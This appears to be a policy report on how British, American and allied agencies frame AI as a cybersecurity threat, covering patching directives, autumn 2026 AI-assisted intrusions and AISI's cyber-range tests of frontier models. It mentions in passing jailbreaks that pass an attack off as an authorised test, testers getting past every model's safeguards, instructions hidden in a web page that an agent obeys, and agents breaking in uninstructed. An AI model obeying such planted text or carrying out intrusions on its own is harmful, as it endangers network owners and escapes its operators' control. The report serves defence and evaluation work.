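# How governments describe AI as a cybersecurity risk, and the measures that follow

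## What the cyber threat from AI is, and who in government describes it

Criminals and spies can use AI models to break into computer systems, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair the weaknesses first. An AI system pursuing some task can also break in without anyone having told it to. Governments agree that all of this matters but disagree about which part is the danger, so an official who worries about neglected hospital servers will spend money differently from one who worries about what next year's models will be able to do.

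### How an intrusion works, and where AI comes in

Most intrusions follow roughly the same four steps. Say a criminal group wants a hospital's patient records. It first needs a way in: perhaps it emails a nurse a link to a fake login page, or it attacks a server that faces the internet, such as the gateway through which staff connect from home. At this point the group usually has only the rights of one ordinary user, so it looks for a way to gain an administrator's privileges. With those it moves through the network from machine to machine, collecting passwords and working out what is kept where. Finally it reaches the target, the records database, and copies it, scrambles it for ransom or destroys it. (Real intruders double back and skip steps, and defenders get a chance to notice them at every stage.)

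Attackers often get in through a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An *exploit* is the code or procedure that uses the flaw. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a *patch*, a correction that every user then has to install. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the maker does not know about, so no patch exists and even a diligent hospital cannot fix it. Attackers can also study a patch to work out what flaw it repairs, then exploit that flaw in hospitals that have not yet installed the patch.

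AI can help at each of the four steps. A model can write the email to the nurse in faultless Norwegian, find a flaw in source code and draft the exploit, or explain an unfamiliar configuration file to a novice. In these cases a person stays in charge and carries the result of one step over to the next, whereas an *agent* does this itself. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint publication of three American agencies, defines agents as systems that can take in information from an environment and act on it autonomously in service of a specified goal. An agent typically consists of a generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. With a command line and a network connection, an agent can at least attempt all four steps in a row. Testers measure how far it gets on a *cyber range*,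 a simulated network on which people practise or measure attacks.

Officials worry most about *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models don't have to be built for hacking to be useful for it, because the skill that finds bugs for a programmer can also find them for an attacker. Developers therefore cannot simply remove the *offensive cyber capability* (the ability to find and exploit weaknesses, or to carry out an intrusion) and keep the useful skill. Instead, they add *safeguards*: they train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting past these safeguards, such as a prompt that presents an attack as an authorised security test. A developer can also keep a model from the general public and give it only to chosen organisations, as the American company Anthropic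 did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

Most of these controls fail once a developer releases an *open-weight* model by publishing its parameters, the numbers produced by training. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot monitor how they use the model or take it back.

### The agencies

In Britain, two bodies produce most of the government's descriptions of the cyber threat from AI. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the defensive arm of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and advises organisations on how to protect their networks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation, often before release, but has no power to block a release. The two bodies emphasise different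 things, probably largely because the NCSC deals with attacks on networks while AISI studies models in a laboratory.

More agencies are involved in the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and also defends the government's most sensitive systems. Prensa Libre's *NSA prepara su mayor reestructuración interna en al menos una década* reports that its director, General Joshua Rudd, who also heads the military's Cyber Command, plans five new organisations within the agency, including one for AI and another for China. The article also describes the NSA's elite hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, which breaks into the world's hardest digital targets. The NSA is therefore one of the agencies that judge how dangerous a model's hacking skill is, and it could use that skill in its own work.

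The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the civilian agency responsible for cyber defence. It can order other civilian agencies to fix their systems, and it advises the companies that run power, water and hospitals. The National Cyber Director coordinates policy from the White House. The Department of Commerce controls exports of sensitive technology and houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI centre tests models. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It also gives the centre the task of leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

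According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 put the Treasury in the lead on a clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. The order also set up a voluntary government review of powerful models before release.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It is the only one of these bodies that has the job of enforcing a general legal duty on developers to assess and reduce their models' serious risks. The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose cyber agencies often issue guidance together.

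### Six answers to three questions

Officials who write cybersecurity guidance have described several roles AI can play in an incident. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of NIST slides from May, describes AI as a victim or target, and also as a deceiver that may help the attacker (as a more convincing phisher) or the defender (as a honeypot, a decoy that lures intruders in). Five months later, the joint American guidance added another role, the source of the incident. According to The National Law Review, the guidance calls this a "control incident", as distinct from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target.

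A *framing* is a government's account of what does the harm, where someone can stop it, and who must act. Suppose a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital's gateway, and the hospital's records leak. One official blames the criminal and tells the hospital to patch faster. Another asks why nobody tested the model before its release. A third points out that the hospital could have used the same model a month earlier to find and close the flaw. All three may be right about the facts, but the part of the problem each official looks at first will shape the response that follows.

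Small differences in definition can also shift responsibility from one party to another. Suppose a hospital runs its own AI agent, and an outsider hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads and obeys. Under The National Law Review's reading of the American guidance, the agent counts as instructed by an attacker, so the event is not primarily a control incident. If the agent does the same thing unprompted, the network logs might look nearly identical, but the event is a control incident, and attention turns to whoever was supposed to contain the agent.

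Governments have produced six main framings.

| What does the harm | Where to stop it | Who must act | Typical holder | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing attackers, with AI's help | In the networks they attack | Network owners and software makers | NCSC, CISA | Faster patching, hardened networks |
| A model with offensive capability | Between training and general release | Government testers, export officials, developers | AISI, NSA, Commerce | Tests, review before release, limits on access |
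| A developer that does not manage its model's risks | In the developer's own procedures | The developer, under a legal duty | EU AI Office | Required assessments and reports |
| An agent that breaks in uninstructed | In the environment where it trains or works | Whoever runs the agent | NIST, NSA and CISA jointly | Containment, monitoring, incident reports |
| Defenders who adopt AI too slowly | In the flaws that nobody has fixed yet | Agencies and infrastructure operators | White House, Treasury | AI-assisted repair, shared findings |
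| Rival states and their models | Where foreign models enter use, and around American laboratories | Intelligence and commerce officials | White House, NIST's AI centre | Assessments of foreign models, protection against theft |

The views in these rows are compatible, and most of their holders believe several at once. The Congressional Research Service reads Executive Order 14409 as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new avenue of attack, which covers at least two rows. The views conflict over which measures to take. If a government keeps a strong model from the public, it also keeps it from most hospitals. If it publishes detailed test results, both defenders and attackers learn from them. An official who thinks the danger lies in slow defenders will therefore see a drawback in the measure that an official worried about the model's capability considers the obvious first step.

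### From "safety" to "security"

Governments at first described cyber risk as one of several risks from AI. In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories warned that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, followed by disinformation. Governments mostly used the word "safety" at the time, and Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute that month. The American institute was set up under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed two days before the summit opened.

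Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. In February, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and directed it to focus on weapons, cyber attacks and crime rather than bias and freedom of speech. It kept the initials AISI, which can confuse readers of older papers because the American institute used them too. On 3 June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, he said national security had for too long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. In the same statement, he promised that the centre would keep commercial AI systems secure to national security standards.

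After its renaming, the American centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its mandate expanded to include foreign competition. According to Investing News Network, its new tasks include studying adversaries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and resisting what the administration regards as overregulation abroad. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave the centre five focus areas: adoption of AI across the American economy, international conditions that favour American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. Dangerous capabilities in American models are not listed as a separate area, although the centre's fuller mandate includes them.

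"Security" also has several meanings. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as building human values into systems, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. AISI works mostly on protecting everyone else from what a model can do, while the American mandate covers both kinds of protection and also rivals. Two governments can therefore announce a move to "AI security" and mean rather different programmes. Both still include cyber risk, which was on the safety list in 2023 and has been near the top of every security list since.

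The international network of these institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

### The "super intelligence" order

American federal documents from the autumn of 2026 may call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI". On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that requires the executive branch to use these terms instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". It applies to correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting. Agencies need not alter earlier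 regulations, presidential actions, contracts or grants.

The official reason for the name change is that "artificial" undersells the technology, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The article also quotes the president, who does not want to hear the word "because it's not artificial". Hindustan Times instead describes the change as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

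The order defines SI as anything that meets the existing definition of artificial intelligence in federal law. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, that definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. A spam filter plausibly qualifies. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out that researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. In the joint guidance of October 2026, "SI agents" means AI agents, not superhuman machines. The agencies address the guidance mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

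The order also set off a round of renaming on top of the one in 2025:

| Earlier name | Later name | In use since |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (AISI) | February 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 |
| CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | By October 2026 |
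| NSA's AI Security Center | Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC) | By October 2026 |
| Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | Super Intelligence Office | November 2026 |

The work seems to have carried on much as before. The Pentagon said that its office's programmes and contracts would continue without interruption, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, which also reports on Marine Corps guidance that the rules on security, privacy and procurement do not change with the name. (The Pentagon itself belongs to the Department of Defense, which has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.)

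The new names make documents harder to find. The order exempts historical documents, but officials have begun to cite some of them under names they never had. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a "2025 SI Action Plan" in its account of NIST's announcement, but the White House published that plan as *America's AI Action Plan*. NIST's page for its centre has the new name at the top and, further down, an assessment of a Chinese model under the old name.

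On 4 October the president announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new body rather than a renamed one. It is a group of senior officials under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so its report is due around the start of February 2027. The definition of "SI" may also change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities of the newest systems. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, "SI" would no longer be a synonym for "AI", and its meaning would differ between documents from before and after the change.

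## AI as an aid to existing attackers, and the push to harden networks

Many of the intrusions that the NCSC and CISA deal with begin with a basic weakness, such as a guessable password. Both agencies expect criminals and hostile states to use AI to find these weaknesses faster and in more places. If they are right, the remedy is the same one they recommended before AI became a concern. Network operators should disconnect systems from the internet if they don't need it, patch the rest, and prepare for intruders to get in anyway.

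### The British forecasts of 2024 and 2025

The NCSC's analysts express probability in a fixed vocabulary that British intelligence bodies share. "Almost certain" means roughly 95% or more, "highly likely" 80–90%, "a realistic possibility" 40–50%, "unlikely" 25–35%, and "a remote chance" 5% or less. In the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, they judged it almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. They expected attackers to get better at what they already did, and some groups to gain more than others. They rated the help from AI on a scale that runs from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift":

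| Task | Most capable states | Other capable states, their commercial suppliers, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers for hire, activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
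| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Extracting data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Novices had the most to gain from using AI for phishing, because a chatbot removes the spelling mistakes that used to give them away. Finding flaws and moving through a network would still depend on human expertise, so any help from AI with those tasks would go mainly to attackers who were already skilled. The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and the analysts told readers to keep that assumption under review.

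By May 2025 the NCSC's main concern had shifted from phishing to software flaws. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI's help in finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attacks on it had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shrink it further. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that every defender would have AI to help by 2027, so it thought a "digital divide" was almost certain to open between systems that kept pace and a large proportion that did not. It considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 because skilled attackers would still have to take part.

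Parts of these forecasts soon looked outdated. In 2024 the analysts expected AI to give novices no help in moving through a network, yet by November 2026 the FBI was describing unskilled attackers who ran complex intrusions with an AI tool. The 2024 forecast covered only two years, so this doesn't strictly prove it wrong. The 2025 forecast about automation applied only to "advanced" attacks. The automated attacks that the NCSC has described since were simple, so the forecast may still be literally correct, but it would have been a bad reason to wait.

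### Spring 2026: Mythos, the banks and the Five Eyes

The agencies' warnings grew more urgent after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, told the agency's annual conference that frontier AI would quickly expose organisations that had neglected the fundamentals, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'*. He also thought such tools could help defenders overall if their makers secured them properly.

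Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expected a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI uncovered flaws that makers had left in their products for years. Engineers call this backlog *technical debt*, meaning work put off to save money that someone must eventually do. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* reports that Whitehouse told organisations to patch internet-facing systems first and then work inwards, and to replace old systems that nobody can patch.

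Financial authorities were worried too. RUSI, a London defence think tank, cited press reports of concern about what Mythos meant for banks, their regulators and the global banking system. By late June the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury had warned about frontier AI, according to a headline in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026). The worry was reasonable, since South Korean financial institutions were among the victims the FBI described later in the year.

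On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint statement to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They also warned that an organisation's assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). A company that reviews its risks once a year could therefore spend much of the year relying on outdated assumptions about attackers.

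Muncaster lists five steps that the agencies recommended to organisations: reducing what outsiders can reach, patching faster, dealing with unsupported systems, tightening control over who can log in to what, and rehearsing their response to an incident. The agencies also told organisations to assume that breaches would happen. They encouraged the use of AI in defence, though none of the five steps requires it.

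### The attacks of autumn 2026

By November the agencies could cite incidents in which attackers had used *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs that automate stages of an intrusion with language models. One of them, ARTEX, began as a tool for *penetration testing*, in which a security team, with the owner's permission, attacks a network to find its weak points.

On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using the AI hacking tool ARTEX since at least August, in sectors including finance, government, energy and healthcare. Some went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours, with little technical skill, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. In South Korea, attackers obtained the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* reports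 that those institutions lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

The three hours reported by the FBI was the fastest case, not the average. The bureau also linked ARTEX to an attack on customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company. The attack involved the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that this figure covers attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles open to the internet, but the count does not show how many belonged to criminals.

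CISA followed on 30 November, saying it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). CISA found that the frameworks let attackers work faster, go after more organisations and try more routes into each one, but don't change the tactics attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. This is about as clear a description of AI as an aid to existing attackers as any agency has made, and it is based on actual incidents rather than a forecast.

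MeriTalk notes that CISA did not give the number of incidents or name the federal agencies involved. "Numerous" might mean a dozen or several hundred. An outsider can't work out what share of intrusions now involves these tools, or whether the attackers did more damage than they would have done without them.

The NCSC had reported several similar incidents in Britain since September, some of which disrupted the victims' operations. The attackers' tools looked for systems open to the internet, tried weak passwords and abused poorly guarded interfaces between programs. They did not use software flaws, either new or known but unpatched, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays a TechCrunch article. This matters for the choice of measures because an organisation that had installed every patch immediately could still have been a victim.

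The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. These figures don't show how much AI has contributed, and they cover a period before the September incidents began. In the same figures, 88% of incidents at large organisations started with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, the misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote service. An organisation can reduce its exposure to all four without knowing whether the attacker uses AI.

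### Patching in days, or in hours

The main American measure is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA issued on 10 June 2026. It is compulsory for federal civilian agencies but does not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems (CISA, *BOD 26-04*, 2026). According to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*, CISA presented the directive partly as a response to AI services that help attackers find and exploit flaws, and linked it to that month's executive order on AI.

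Agencies have far more flaws than they can fix at once, so the directive ranks them by four criteria: whether an outsider can reach the system from the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, whether an attacker can automate every step of the exploit, and whether the exploit gives total or only partial control of the system. According to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, CISA's Chris Butera told reporters that agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it meets at least three of these criteria.

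Suppose an agency's remote-access gateway faces the internet and has a flaw that criminals already exploit automatically to take full control. All four factors raise the risk, so the agency has three days to fix the flaw. It must also check whether anyone got in earlier, since a patch does not usually remove an intruder. A fix can probably wait for the next major upgrade if the flaw is in an internal machine, is not known to have been exploited, takes manual work to exploit and gives only partial control. Agencies can also change a deadline by reducing the risk, for example by taking the gateway off the internet, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes.

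The ranking makes the three-day deadline more plausible than it sounds, because CISA found that only about 1% of agencies' vulnerabilities needed a fix that quickly, while more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. The law firm Wiley Rein still called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It noted that agencies may struggle to verify the answers to some of the questions, and that the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch. AFCEA reports that, on the day CISA issued the directive, Butera told reporters the agency had decided against a 24-hour deadline because it wanted one that agencies could meet. Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timelines.

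The NCSC asks for more speed but has less power to require it. On 1 December 2026 its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* after AISI found that two OpenAI models could break into its hardest simulated network without human help. Haigh warned that this does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but he thought the simulated network might be better defended than many real ones.

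Haigh advised organisations to identify and address vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine. He said they should know which systems they have connected and who owns each one, remove internet access where nobody needs it, and take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them properly. He also called for continuous monitoring, tested backups, and the ability to isolate a compromised system while essential services keep running. For accounts, he recommended stronger protection for administrators and the use of passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's device.

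British organisations thus have advice to act within hours, while American civilian agencies have an order to act within days. The gap is narrower in practice, because CISA's accompanying guidance suggests applying critical patches within 2 to 24 hours after a flaw enters the catalogue. Faster patching does little against the intrusions that the NCSC saw in the autumn, because it doesn't fix weak passwords. The advice to disconnect systems and strengthen logins probably matters more there.

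### Encryption

On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA applied much the same reasoning to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and lets computers verify each other's identity. American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers. They did not identify the affected systems. They expected criminals and hostile states to get similar capabilities eventually, so they urged government and industry to upgrade first.

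The statement builds on Executive Order 14412 of June 2026, "Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks". The order speeds up the move to *post-quantum cryptography*, which is meant to resist future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Agencies have until 2035 to finish, with tighter deadlines for their most important systems, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*. The NSA now wants operators of classified and military networks to accelerate immediately, and to isolate and monitor any system they can't fix straight away, CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports.

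The agencies are hurrying everyone towards post-quantum methods that AI researchers have also begun to probe. Anthropic had reported progress against "structured lattice" cryptography, the family to which the main post-quantum standards belong. The move still makes sense, because a large quantum computer would break today's common public-key methods outright, whereas Anthropic says its results have no practical consequences for current security systems. But the research means organisations should expect to change their encryption more than once. Upgrading also does not protect data that intruders have already copied, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later.

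### The case against relying on network owners

Under this framing, network owners do nearly all the work. The agencies also ask ordinary software makers for safer products. Whitehouse wants them to adopt memory safety, which rules out a common class of programming error, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. The cryptography statement includes AI developers in the upgrade effort, but the advice on intrusions sets no conditions on releasing a model. If a developer released a model that doubled the number of successful attacks, the advice to a hospital would still be to patch faster.

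The agencies reasonably answer that nobody can count on containing the capability. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to GCHQ, noted that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models. It concluded that defenders could no longer safely assume attackers were many months behind the frontier. The FBI found that attackers' copies of ARTEX mostly ran on Chinese models, which neither the NCSC nor CISA can do much about. Strong network defences help whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none.

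This shows that hardening is necessary, but demands on developers may still be useful. ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and those companies can watch for misuse and close accounts. The agencies probably say nothing about developers as much because of their limited powers as because of their beliefs. CISA can give orders to civilian agencies but has no comparable authority over AI companies.

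A more serious difficulty is that organisations have neglected this same advice for years. In early 2024 the NCSC's *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI* attributed most ransomware incidents to poor security habits rather than sophisticated techniques. The NCSC's *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated"* covers Horne's first major speech as the agency's head, in which he warned of a widening gap between the risks and Britain's ability to handle them. A year later, in *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, RUSI's Jarnecki (2025) noted that highly significant incidents had risen by 50% and doubted that British strategy was working fast enough. In November 2026 Horne was still blaming the failure to implement even basic protections.

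Haigh concedes that none of his advice is new. The tools and standards already exist, he argues, and "what is new is the urgency". Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, gives perhaps the best reason for that urgency. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Attackers can now use an AI agent to search even a small organisation's forgotten website or old code, so being obscure no longer offers protection. If Roth is right, neglecting these systems has become much more dangerous, which makes Haigh's advice more valuable.

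That is a good reason for an organisation to act, but weak evidence that it will. A town council with a fifteen-year-old records system doesn't get a larger budget just because the risk has gone up. Law can help. Directive 26-04 binds US federal agencies, and Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill extends security duties to more companies. But binding deadlines don't always carry penalties. CISA's 2021 directive on known exploited vulnerabilities, for example, did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek.

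Roth also doubts that better detection can close the gap, because an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to take a working system offline can take an hour. CISA's advice partly addresses this by telling organisations to name in advance the people authorised to contain an attack, so that nobody has to find a manager in the middle of the night. Ireland's cyber agency adds that current attack tools work quickly at the expense of stealth, so they are likely to trigger decoys. Defenders could lose that advantage as soon as someone builds a stealthier tool.

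CISA's exercises suggest how much the quality of defence matters. In August 2026 it described two simulated attacks on critical infrastructure organisations that had asked for them. At the first organisation, CISA's team took over several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security staff noticing. At the second, the staff caught and isolated the initial intrusion (Bennet, 2026, *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*). The agencies' strategy depends on organisations like the first learning to defend themselves as well as the second did, but the NCSC's analysts had already judged it almost certain that a large proportion of systems would not keep up.

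## AI models as an offensive capability to be measured: the British tests

AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its researchers connect a new frontier model to a simulated network, tell it to break in, and record how far it gets. They treat hacking skill as a property of the model, whoever uses it, and think a government should find out how skilled a model is before criminals or hostile states do. The NCSC and CISA learn about attackers' tools mainly from intrusions, so they often hear of a new tool only after someone has used it, whereas AISI tests the models that such tools run on.

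There is good reason to start by testing the model, because its copies are identical and a dozen careful trials can therefore reveal something about what every user could get out of it. Human hackers differ from one another, and nobody can examine them in advance. Trials also let officials avoid relying on the developer, which may have commercial reasons to exaggerate or understate a model's abilities. According to Clarke, in *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*, Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could do some hacking tasks better than humans. AISI had access to the model and could check that claim.

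### From puzzles to networks

AISI's simplest tests are *capture-the-flag* challenges, a format that comes from hacking competitions. The model has to exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to retrieve a hidden "flag", typically a short string of text. It passes if it returns the right flag, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attempt. Each challenge tests a particular skill, such as reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code.

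AISI sorts these narrow tasks into technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert levels. Models' success rate on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from DSIT, AISI's parent department. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

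A real intruder has to combine many such skills and recover when one of them fails. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute began building its own cyber ranges. The public challenges it had been adapting were unrealistic and too simple for advanced systems, and they barely represented defenders' monitoring. On a range, the model starts at one machine with a goal and a set of tools. It issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next without human help, sometimes for many hours. AISI records whether the model reaches the goal and, if the range has a planned route, how many of its steps the model completes.

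The results depend heavily on how long AISI lets the model work. Models read and write text in *tokens*, fragments about the size of a short word, and AISI caps the number of tokens in each attempt, much like a limit on an attacker's time and money. AISI used 2.5 million tokens per task to track trends in the narrow suite, but up to 100 million on its ranges, where recent models were still improving as they reached the cap. A failed attempt therefore shows only that the model did not succeed within that limit.

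AISI also ran its most recent range tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. If a model refuses to attack, the tester can't tell whether it was capable of the attack, and someone else may later find a jailbreak or steal the model's parameters. AISI studies the safeguards separately. DSIT reports that the time its testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. The danger to the public depends on what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards, which the tests without safeguards measure, and on how much work that takes, which the jailbreak tests measure.

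### How fast the skill grows

To measure a trend, AISI estimates how long each of its narrow tasks would take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to calculate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in expert time) at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date to calculate how long the time horizon takes to double.

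In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of AI models on cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The time horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

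A rough calculation shows the size of the jump. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt, less than a year after the release of Sonnet 4.5. (Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend line to begin with, so the true jump was probably smaller.)

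By this point the suite had almost no tasks left that were difficult for the newest models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI could not see where these models would start to fail. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token cap. Without the cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. It could calculate one only with the cap in place, which understates what the models can do.

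The direction of the trend is much more certain than its speed. AISI had few human timings for its longest tasks, and different experts might have been faster or slower. But the trend did not depend on a single release, since the pre-Mythos estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. Results from METR, an American non-profit that measures models on software tasks, implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

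### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first well-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The network is small and weakly defended, nobody monitors it, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

In April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the earlier models, completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. Much of its lead came from those three runs. If those runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, the other seven attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

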